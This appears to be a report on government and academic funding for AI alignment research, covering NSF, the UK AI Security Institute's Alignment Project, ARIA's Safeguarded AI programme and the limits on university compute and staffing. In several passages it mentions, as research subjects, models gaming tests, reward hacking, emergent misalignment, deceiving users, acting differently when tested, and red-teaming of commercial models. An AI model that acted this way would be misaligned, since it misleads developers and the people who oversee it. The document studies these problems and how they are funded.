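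Computer science would be cut more deeply than AI, which gets money from many parts of NSF. The computer science directorate's budget would fall from $933 million in 2025 to $346 million under the 2027 request. Across the agency, the number of graduate students NSF supports would fall from 40,200 to 13,000. NSF expects that it would award 2,100 research grants instead of 5,800, and fund 7 per cent of research proposals instead of 18 per cent. At that success rate, an unfamiliar topic like alignment would suffer more than most, for the reason the example of three reviewers illustrates.

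Neither chamber of Congress has accepted these cuts. The House proposed $7 billion, a reduction of 20 per cent, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In its report, the House committee also repeatedly tells NSF to prioritise AI, quantum computing and other new technologies. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, treats such instructions as part of a shift at NSF from basic science towards applications (*FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). If so, a bigger AI budget would do little for long-term alignment research.

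An enacted budget also does not guarantee grants. By April 2026, NSF had made 613 awards in the fiscal year that began the previous October, about a fifth of the usual number, according to APS News (2026). The shortfall affected every directorate, including computer science. NSF may have caught up later in the year, but a professor who expected to hire a student that spring could not count on the money. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend funds. The Senate's bill would require NSF to issue its funding calls on time.

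### Did the events of 2026 bring new money?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the week of Kratsios's hearing, and Obernolte cited it as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. His committee had already approved the CAISI bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported $100 million.

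Even if the bill becomes law, CAISI may not get the full amount. Bills like this one authorise spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide. A 2022 law authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, but Congress provided less than half of that.

That autumn, the White House also reached an accord with AI companies, announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI with China. None of this visibly changed the main science budget. The bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee released in mid-November would give NSF only about 1 per cent more than the year before. In its summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the committee justifies the money for NSF and NIST by the need to keep the United States at the forefront of fields such as AI. The summary has no item for AI safety, though the bill's detailed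 instructions could still include smaller sums for it, and agencies could redirect money they already have. Congress had not agreed on a final budget by then, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

### Why Britain did more

Britain faced most of the same obstacles and created a well-funded body anyway. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that had secured the country's Covid-19 vaccines. Ministers wanted Britain to build and use the new models as well as make them safe. In June they chose as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published a warning about the race towards superhuman AI, and safety became the taskforce's main work. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety that November and turned the taskforce into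 a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

Britain then began to fund alignment grants. In 2024, ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The institute launched its own alignment fund with an initial £15 million in July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The estimate of about $60 million a year for all governments leaves out ARIA's programme, so it understates what Britain has committed.

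Several explanations for low spending apply to Britain as much as to the United States. Effective altruism began in Oxford, so British officials were at least as likely as American ones to associate alignment with the movement. The risk was as speculative in Britain as in the United States. British civil servants earn far less than lab researchers, but the UK AI Security Institute still recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. These factors may help keep spending low everywhere, but they can't explain the difference between the two countries.

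Having an agency responsible for the work partly explains Britain's spending, but a government also has to be willing to pay for it. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 but gave it only $10 million a year. Sunak's personal attention to the subject may have mattered more than any feature of the British research system.

National interest probably mattered too. Google had bought Britain's leading AI lab, DeepMind, in 2014, so Britain could seek influence through safety without holding back a leading British-owned company. This is a guess, and ministers did not give it as a reason. When they launched the alignment fund, they said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". The White House similarly justified its research clause by the need for AI that the military could trust. In both countries, alignment was easier to support when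 officials could connect it to something the government already wanted.

### Canada, the European Union and China

Canada, too, provided little money for the task. Its 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI Safety Institute, about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing power. The institute also supports Britain's alignment fund, which lets it take part in a larger programme than it could run alone.

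The European Union comes closest to an explicit policy that industry should pay, since its AI Act leaves the work of reducing serious risks to developers. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. EU research programmes also support "trustworthy AI", but the term covers privacy and fairness as well, so it is hard to tell how much of the funding goes to alignment.

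China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also called for AI to be safe and controllable, but its firmest targets were economic. CSIS describes China as using industrial policy across all of AI, including research. Public spending on alignment is especially hard to identify in China because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A budget for "AI safety" could pay mostly for cybersecurity or for controlling what chatbots say about politics.

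## What have public programmes funded so far?

Public programmes have funded a lot of research on making AI systems safe, but much less on alignment itself. The largest group of winners in an open NSF call worked on robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines. The UK AI Security Institute funded 60 alignment projects with money from government, companies and philanthropists, then dropped its plan for a second round in 2026. ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, put one expert in charge of a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees. The programme now concentrates on secure software.

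Most results are still to come, because researchers spend a grant over several years. The table separates what each funder promised from what it has awarded.

| Programme | Promised | Awarded | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million for 2023 and 2024 | $10.9 million in the first round, at least $2.3 million in the second | Unclear; the longest grants can run until 2028 |
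| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | About £27 million | Unclear; the institute pays monthly in arrears |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million for 2024 to 2027 | All the money for tools by May 2026, but only part of the money for applications | Unclear; the programme ends in late 2027 |

### NSF's open call

NSF made its first 11 awards in 2023, two more than it had planned for that round. The average award was about $990,000. NSF published a short summary of each project, and they divide roughly like this:

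| Subject | Projects | Lead universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 5 | Princeton, Virginia, Pennsylvania, Illinois, Nebraska |
| General methods for systems that learn | 3 | Wisconsin, Michigan, Pennsylvania |
| Generative AI, including language models | 2 | Harvard, UCLA |
| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech |

The Virginia team planned to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic situations, then correct the software so that it would not repeat its failures. Researchers at Princeton proposed a supervisor that watches a robot continuously and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. The Illinois project builds on Simplex, an older engineering design in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over from a complicated one before the system reaches a dangerous state.

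Only two summaries are clearly about generative AI. The Harvard researchers wanted to develop checks and fail-safes that would give mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. The UCLA team, working with Illinois, planned to verify and enforce safety limits on AI systems that generate sequences, as language models do, and hoped to align them with human values.

The robotics projects have some bearing on alignment because a monitor that stops a robot resembles one that stops an AI agent from deleting the wrong files. But a monitor needs a rule for when to step in. Engineers can require a robot to stay a metre away from people and measure whether it does, while nobody has an equally precise rule for whether an answer misleads the user.

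This difference probably helps explain who won. Researchers who work on vehicles and robots were used to defining safety as precisely as the call required. Alignment projects were eligible, since NSF's list of dangers included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", but they had more trouble defining safety that precisely. Timing also mattered, because NSF posted the call three months after the release of ChatGPT, when few university groups had done much research on large language models.

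The count may understate the work on language models, because a project on general methods can test those methods on any kind of system. The Wisconsin researchers, for instance, proposed ways of detecting data unlike a system's training data. Their group has since published methods for detecting fabricated claims in a language model's output.

Even so, the programme spent little on language models. If the two generative AI projects received average awards, they cost about $2 million together. The later $800,000 award to Illinois for language models brings the total to $2.8 million, about a fifth of the $13.2 million in identified awards. Unless the rest of the second round favoured language models, the programme spent less on them than the $5 million Open Philanthropy had contributed to it.

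NSF's ambitious test of success was whether developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems were safe to use in unpredictable conditions, and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. No developer of a leading language model can do this yet, and 11 projects were unlikely to make it possible in three years. Papers, software and trained students are more realistic results, and the first three-year projects do not end until around late 2026.

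NSF has since archived the programme. It had planned only two deadlines, so the programme expired rather than being cancelled, but NSF's 2027 budget request includes no separate sum for a successor.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund designed for alignment research from the start. By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million.

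Much of this fund is not public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, along with philanthropists, venture investors and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The AI Security Institute names every contributor but does not say how much the others gave, so the public share could be up to £21.4 million. The estimate of $60 million a year for all governments counted the whole fund, so it is too high for this fund.

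More than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to the UK AI Security Institute for funding. The institute judged their first, short applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the quality of the team. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7.5 per cent, compared with NSF's usual rate of roughly one in four. Most unsuccessful applicants had written only the short application, and about 59 per cent of the shortlisted teams won a grant, so the process wasted less of applicants' time than the low overall success rate suggests.

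In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described £27 million as available for research. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later put the amount awarded at over £27 million, for over 60 projects, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. Winners could also get cloud computing and credits for commercial AI models, and if the total includes their value, the average cash grant was smaller.

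Without the extra contributions, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects at £450,000 each. After his team reviewed the applications, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, appealed publicly for more money. He counted about 100 very promising proposals and a shortfall of £13 million to £17 million. The new partners' £12 million nearly covered the lower figure, and OpenAI's share was enough for about 12 projects.

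One of the funded projects, run by LawZero, addresses the problem that training language models on ordinary web text teaches them to imitate people, including people who are lying or arguing for their own side. LawZero wants its system to track where each statement came from and how far to trust it, so that it can distinguish "someone claims this" from "this is true". LawZero also trains the component that checks the system's hypotheses to have as little agency as possible, because a checker with its own goals might have a reason to deceive.

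The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape behaviour. One part of their project concerns memory. An employer who tests an employee's honesty the same way twice will probably get caught, because the employee remembers the first test, but a developer can make an AI system forget and put it in the same situation a thousand times. Bergemann and Morris want to know what kinds of control this makes possible, and what happens as a system adapts to its users' preferences over time.

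Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on training, the process of searching through a model's possible settings for ones that produce few errors. The usual methods work like a ball rolling downhill, and it is hard to predict which of many valleys the ball will stop in. Silverstein and a colleague developed a method that behaves more like a ball rolling without friction, and the settings it visits follow a known probability distribution. If this works for large models, developers might be able to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. They would still need a way to recognise which solutions are aligned.

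Some of the funded projects may be existing research relabelled as alignment work, since economists were studying incentives and physicists were studying optimisation long before the institute offered them money. But its staff spent four weeks with each shortlisted team working out how the project would help alignment, which makes relabelling harder than in a call that judges only a written proposal.

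The institute announced the grants on 20 February 2026, three months after it had planned to tell applicants the outcome, though winners may have heard earlier. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute paid for them directly. The longest will therefore finish in 2028. A few of the short ones should already be over, but projects that short are more likely to test an idea than to settle a question.

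### Can the labs influence the fund?

A lab that helps pay for outside research might steer it away from subjects that could embarrass the lab. The Alignment Project has some protection against this. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution goes through Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that administers the grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The institute runs the selection process, and OpenAI says its money has no influence on it. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

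The order of events supports OpenAI's account. Irving was still looking for money after his team had chosen about 100 proposals, so partners who joined in response could not have shaped that choice. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the fund from its launch, so the timing does not rule out their influence.

The separation is less complete among the fund's advisers, who guide its direction and research focus. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven of them. One works at Google DeepMind, which is not among the fund's contributors. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third is Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation, LawZero, won a grant. Separate reviewers judged the proposals, so none of this is evidence of favouritism, but the institute could reduce suspicion by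 publishing its rules on when advisers must step aside.

NSF was stricter with its partners, at least on paper. It barred employees of Open Philanthropy and of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, from taking part in any proposal, including by writing a letter of support.

A subtler risk is that the institute might hesitate to fund work that would damage its relationship with the labs, because its main job is testing their models and it depends on them for early access. The fund may emphasise theory so heavily because labs neglect long-term work, or because such work was easier to agree on with partners who sell today's models. The first explanation seems more likely, because Irving and his colleagues had argued for theoretical work for years and later left to do more of it.

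### The missing second round

In February 2026 the British government said that a second round would open that summer, but the round did not open. By August the institute had closed applications and said, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

One likely cause is that the people who ran the fund left. Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment non-profit, to found Resolution, which they first called Sequent. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It will use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental work, and hopes to find good reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. Its founders chose not to join an AI lab, partly because they might need to warn the public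 if they find alignment is harder than expected.

They found far more money outside government, though they did not say that government had held them back. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, with another $52 million if the organisation hires well and needs the computing power. The guaranteed part alone is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to give a small part of the money to other researchers.

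The departures may also affect the existing 60 projects. The institute had offered each team support from an alignment researcher on its staff, and it now has fewer of these researchers.

A shortage of public money looks like a weaker explanation. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. However, the announcement came after the summer, so the institute may have been short of money when it made its decision. The announcement also did not mention alignment grants, and was instead about testing powerful models and protecting the country from cyberattacks and biological threats.

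The institute's other grant schemes are only a partial substitute. Its first scheme supported 20 projects on the effects of AI in systems such as financial markets and energy grids. A second, the Challenge Fund, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Some of that work will help alignment researchers, but neither scheme was meant mainly for them.

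### Safeguarded AI

ARIA uses a programme-director model, in which one expert sets a technical goal, chooses the teams and can stop or redirect their work. The first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024, was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years on the idea that mathematics could guarantee the safety of AI systems.

Dalrymple's plan relied on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find. Experts first write a mathematical model of the system that an AI will control, such as a power grid. They then write a specification of acceptable behaviour, which might set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI system proposes a way of controlling the grid and supplies a certificate, a piece of mathematics showing that the proposal meets the specification. A small, trusted program called the "gatekeeper" checks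 the certificate, and the proposal goes into use only if the certificate passes.

A made-up example shows how little the checker needs to know. Let *x* be how far the grid's frequency has drifted from its target, in hertz. Suppose that each second the AI's controller removes a fifth of the drift, and outside disturbances *d* then add or subtract up to 0.05 hertz:

*x*(next) = 0.8 × *x* + *d*.

The AI claims that if the drift starts within 0.25 hertz, it will stay there. The checker confirms this by calculating the worst case, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the drift never leaves the range. This check works regardless of how the AI arrived at 0.25 or whether the AI is honest.

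The proof is useful only if the model is right. If real disturbances reach 0.1 hertz, the drift could climb towards 0.5 hertz even though the proof is correct. Real systems also have far more variables. When the controller is a neural network, people usually can't write a certificate by hand, so researchers train another network to produce one and then verify the certificate for every state the system could be in.

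Dalrymple originally hoped to show that powerful AI could be profitable under these conditions, and so persuade governments and companies to use it only through gatekeepers. The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials. For the machine-learning part, he planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, which would train AI systems to use the tools. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

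He cancelled this competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that several leading models in a row had been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have most of the abilities he had meant to pay for, and thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. The £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, went to the tools instead.

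Good evidence supported his judgement. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what its specification requires, used to be extremely slow. Experts needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a core component for operating systems. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks that required general-purpose language models to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the easiest of three programming languages and 27 per cent in the hardest, although nobody had trained them specially for ARIA's purposes. The tasks are much smaller than seL4, so the results don't show that the models can verify a whole operating system.

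ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of projects in areas like energy and logistics to concentrate on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that the most dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, and faster progress had made this unrealistic. After this change, Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme, took over as director. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI* that she considers it less likely that countries will agree on gatekeepers in time, so the programme now tries to make society better able to withstand powerful AI.

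The changes show that a programme director can redirect a programme quickly, which an open call doesn't allow. NSF could not easily have taken back a grant because commercial models had improved. But the speed hurt applicants, who had spent months on proposals that nobody would read. It also made the programme's direction depend heavily on a few people's forecast, which could have been wrong.

The programme has also moved away from alignment. It at first aimed to control what powerful AI systems could do, but now aims mainly to protect software from attackers. Ammann's open questions include how well alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. The programme therefore relies partly on other people to solve alignment, because more reliable AI systems will be more useful for writing proofs.

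ARIA's tools could still help alignment researchers. Developers often reward a model when its code passes a set of tests, and models sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. A proof is harder to cheat because it has to cover every possible case, so Dalrymple hopes that AI labs will use the tools in training. The tools would also store each result with a checked proof, let many AI agents work on the same problem at once, and help people review the specifications, since a proof cannot show that a specification is the right one.

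ARIA launched the £20 million cybersecurity call in May 2026. It offers three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to write important software and prove that it is secure. In each eight-week cycle, a team will spend six weeks building and verifying a component. A separate group of experts, funded with another £2 million to £3 million, will then attack it for a week, and the team will spend the last week studying the attacks and choosing a harder target. The attackers are necessary because a proof covers only what its specification mentions, so a program can meet its specification and still have a weakness that nobody thought to rule out.

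The first projects were supposed to run from 1 September 2026 to November 2027, long enough for about eight cycles. In December ARIA had still not announced the winners. It was accepting further applications in quarterly batches, but teams that start later will have fewer cycles before the programme ends.

Results are mostly early-stage. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified promising uses for AI. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet show that a certified AI system performs well in practice.

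The theoretical work is further along. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks several theory projects as closed, which may only mean that they finished on schedule. One of these, by Vanessa Kosoy on the mathematics of learning and AI safety, was among the closest to alignment. Other theory projects, at universities such as Oxford, York and Birmingham, were still active. ARIA wants the theory teams to produce a single definition, about as long as a dissertation, of the mathematical languages that the tools will use. In April 2026, two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining safety certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. Their method addresses the problem that proofs have usually become much harder as systems grow, but whether it helps with large systems will depend on the tools and cybersecurity projects.

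### Programmes elsewhere

Other governments have announced money for related work, usually under broader headings. Only part of each announced sum below pays for alignment research.

| Funder | Programme | Date | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research and testing; the institute also backs the Alignment Project |
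| European Union | TAILOR research network | 2020 | about €12 million | "Trustworthy AI", including fairness and privacy |
| DARPA, United States | AI Next | 2018 | over $2 billion over several years | Mostly new AI capabilities, with some work on explanation and robustness |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's AI Safety Institute in 2024 | 2022 | S$50 million | Privacy and other trust technologies as well as AI safety |
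| China | National AI plan | 2017 | no separate sum for safety | Safe and controllable AI as one goal among many |

A total for this table would be meaningless, because DARPA's campaign is many times larger than everything else in it and was mainly about making AI more capable. Some money may also be counted twice, since anything Canada's institute gives to the Alignment Project also counts towards the British fund. The Canadian figure, C$10 million a year, is somewhat smaller than the yearly cost of NSF's programme and has to cover testing and other work as well as research grants.

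## What holds alignment research back in universities?

University researchers can run many useful alignment experiments on a few chips, with models that anyone can download. But they can't train a model as large as the ones AI labs sell, or look inside those models, which rules out some experiments. Low pay, slow administration and career rules that favour established topics hold back the research they can do, including theoretical work that needs little computing power.

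### How much compute an academic has

AI experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing. One respondent said getting a GPU on the university's cluster could take two or three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines.

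The sample was small, and people unhappy with their equipment may be more likely to answer such a survey. But in a larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62 per cent of 229 language-technology researchers had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people, some of them presumably at large companies, had 86 per cent of the GPUs reported. Newer figures seem to be scarce, since *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey.

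According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), academic labs made about 65 per cent of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s. Allen and Taufer report that companies made nearly 90 per cent of all notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university that year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that Anthropic had computing power equal to more than 1 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. A fairer comparison with a professor's four GPUs would count only the chips used for safety research, because the labs use most of their chips to serve customers and develop products.

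Anthropic reported using about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety. If it used half of its 1 million H100s for research, about 30,000 would have gone to safety, or about 250 for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted. The academic's four GPUs, if they are A100s (the model before the H100), are together equivalent to little more than one H100. Even if Glass.ai missed four-fifths of Anthropic's safety staff, each person would have about 50 H100s.

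### Which experiments fit a university budget

Much alignment research needs far less compute than this. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, takes a small fraction of the time needed to train the model from scratch. As a rough rule,

*t* = *T* × *d* ÷ *D*,

where *T* is the time that full training would take on the same chips, *D* is the amount of text it uses and *d* is the amount used for fine-tuning.

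Khandelwal and colleagues measured *T* for Pythia, a family of open models built for research. Fully training the version with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would take 170 days on four A100s. That training uses about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about eight minutes, plus the time to load the model and the data. A student could try dozens of fine-tuned versions in a day.

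Here is what four A100s would allow:

| Experiment | Time on four A100s | Practical for a university group? |
|---|---|---|
| Record and alter the internal numbers of a 7-billion-parameter model | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Fine-tune that model on 10 million tokens | About 8 minutes, plus set-up | Yes |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch | 18 days | Yes, occasionally |
| Compare two ways of training the 1-billion-parameter model, with three runs of each | 108 days | Only for a patient group |
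| Train a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 170 days | Hardly; eight H100s would take 32 days |
| Train a model like the ones labs sell | Far longer than any grant | No |

Researchers need comparisons like the one in the fourth row to learn how training affects a model's behaviour. To test whether removing certain texts from the training data stops a model from learning to deceive, they have to train one model with the texts and one without, then repeat both runs to check that any difference isn't due to chance. A 1-billion-parameter model may also be too weak to deceive anyone, in which case finding no deception would reveal little about larger models.

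Equipment costs affect which questions academics choose to study. Most respondents to the 2024 survey used GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57 per cent used them to analyse models. Only 17 per cent trained language or vision models from scratch, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. A machine with four A100 GPUs cost about $85,000 in 2024, roughly half of the $172,000 a year that an $800,000 NSF grant might leave for research.

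Better software is the cheapest remedy for limited computing power. Training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100 GPUs took 41 days with standard settings. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days by testing combinations of existing methods for saving time and memory. Buying hardware also costs less than renting it if a group uses it long enough. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But a university that buys its own also has to pay for electricity and maintenance.

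Sharing computing resources also helps. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, describes typical campus clusters as having a few hundred GPUs, which researchers have to queue for. The US government's pilot for a national AI computing resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But according to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national academic systems from 2014 to 2023. Switzerland has been more ambitious. A respondent to the 2024 survey mentioned a plan for all the country's universities to share a stock of H100 GPUs, which Khandelwal and colleagues checked and put at 10,000.

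Philanthropists have bought compute for a few alignment groups. Open Philanthropy gave $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. At the 2024 price of about $30,000 each, this would buy 86 H100s. That is far more compute than four A100s, but only about a third of the number calculated above for a single Anthropic safety researcher.

### What outsiders can learn about a model

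Researchers with access only to a model's public interface can send it text and read its replies. They can measure how often the model flatters users or makes false claims, and whether it behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested, but they can't find out why it does these things. The company may also change or withdraw the model before another group can repeat the experiment.

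University researchers can download an open-weight model's parameters, study its internals and train it further, so they can do interpretability work without a lab's permission. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek as not too far behind the leading models in quality, so findings from them may well apply to the models people use most.

Access to a system can matter more than having as much compute as its developer. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) says that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), his group at Berkeley, beat superhuman Go programs with a silly strategy that a human player would have seen through. This showed that a system can perform far above human level and still have a serious weakness that ordinary play doesn't reveal.

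Most companies that release a model's parameters keep its training data and intermediate versions private, so researchers who find bad behaviour in the model can't easily tell which stage of training caused it. The Pythia models come with both, but the largest is far smaller than today's leading models.

Some research questions require access to a lab's internal systems. Outsiders can't compare a commercial model before and after its safety training, examine how an unreleased model behaves when the company's staff use it, or check whether internal monitoring missed a problem. Even a university with plenty of compute would need the lab's help to do any of this.

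Testing a company's model without its help can be risky. To learn when a model will deceive its users, an alignment researcher may send it thousands of prompts that look like an attack. The company's terms may forbid this, and its automatic systems may close the account during the experiment. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they did such work or published the results.

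"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that the major AI developers commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits over safety research in the public interest, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. The main difficulty is deciding who qualifies. A request for instructions on making a weapon looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from someone testing the model's safeguards, so a company would need to check who its testers are or review their plans. An independent reviewer would be a better choice for this than the company itself, which could exclude its critics.

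*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that labs' own access programmes don't solve this problem, because they reach too narrow a group, are underfunded and aren't independent of the company's interests. A safe harbour would make existing access less risky, but it would not let anyone look inside a closed model.

### Credits and other help from companies

In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants for safety research on open-weight models, worth up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model fine-tuning service. At the Amazon price that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, $50,000 would rent about three A100s for a year. This would nearly double the computing power available to a typical academic, who wouldn't have to buy or maintain a machine.

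Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) includes some topics that are central to alignment. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task also misbehaves in unrelated situations. The company wants to know when this happens and whether ordinary training data could cause it by accident. It also suggests studying whether early signs can predict reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Both projects require many small training runs, so fine-tuning credits suit them well.

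Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in other parts of the list. It had recently released its own open-weight models, and several of the listed topics concern making such models safer to release. The research could still be good, and the company invites proposals on other topics. But if many university groups choose their projects from lists like this one, companies will have a lot of influence over what academics study.

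Credits can also leave a group dependent on one supplier. They can't pay a student's salary, and when they run out, the group has to find money to continue or move its experiments to another system. A researcher may hesitate to criticise a company that could refuse the next application. This is a reason for caution, not evidence that credits have biased anyone's results, and groups that also have their own GPUs or a public grant have less reason to worry.

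Internships and joint projects with companies offer much more compute. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* notes that they give some academics access to company clusters with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Internships and joint projects also show students up close what a company job would be like.

### Pay and the loss of people

McAleese's 2023 estimate used a median salary of $360,000 for Anthropic. A doctoral student at a leading American university receives roughly $50,000 a year, so someone who turns down an Anthropic job to spend five years on a doctorate gives up about $1.5 million. This figure may be too high because new recruits may earn less than the median, but it leaves out shares, which have been worth far more than salaries for many Anthropic employees.

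Research grants can't close a gap this large. The $172,000 a year from the NSF example would pay less than half of one such salary, though it could support perhaps two doctoral students. University groups therefore rely heavily on people still in training, and many leave once they can work independently.

Most people with new AI doctorates now go to industry. In the Taulbee survey, which collects figures from North American computing departments, about 71 per cent took industry jobs in 2022 and 20 per cent took academic ones. In 2011 the shares were just over 40 per cent each. The figures cover all of AI, and alignment researchers may choose differently because many of them care about more than pay.

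Russell lists where four of his centre's recent graduates went in the year to April 2023. One joined DeepMind, one became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, one stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher and one went to FAR.ai, a new non-profit for AI safety research. Four people are far too few to establish a trend, but their choices show that researchers who leave a university don't always join a private lab.

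A graduate who joins a lab may keep working on alignment, with more compute and better access to models. The university loses more when a professor leaves, because a professor who trains one doctoral student a year could produce 25 alignment researchers over a career. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding researchers, went on to lead AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Samuel Bowman of New York University moved to Anthropic. Some moves are temporary, though. Pieter Abbeel, another of CHAI's founding researchers, kept his Berkeley professorship when he worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

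### Careers that reward established topics

New professors usually have about six years to earn a permanent post. They need publications, good references and, in many departments, grants. Allen and Taufer report from experience that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellent research, and they cite a study in which other science professors said the same. If so, a young professor has good reason to choose a topic that funders already support, even if another seems more important.

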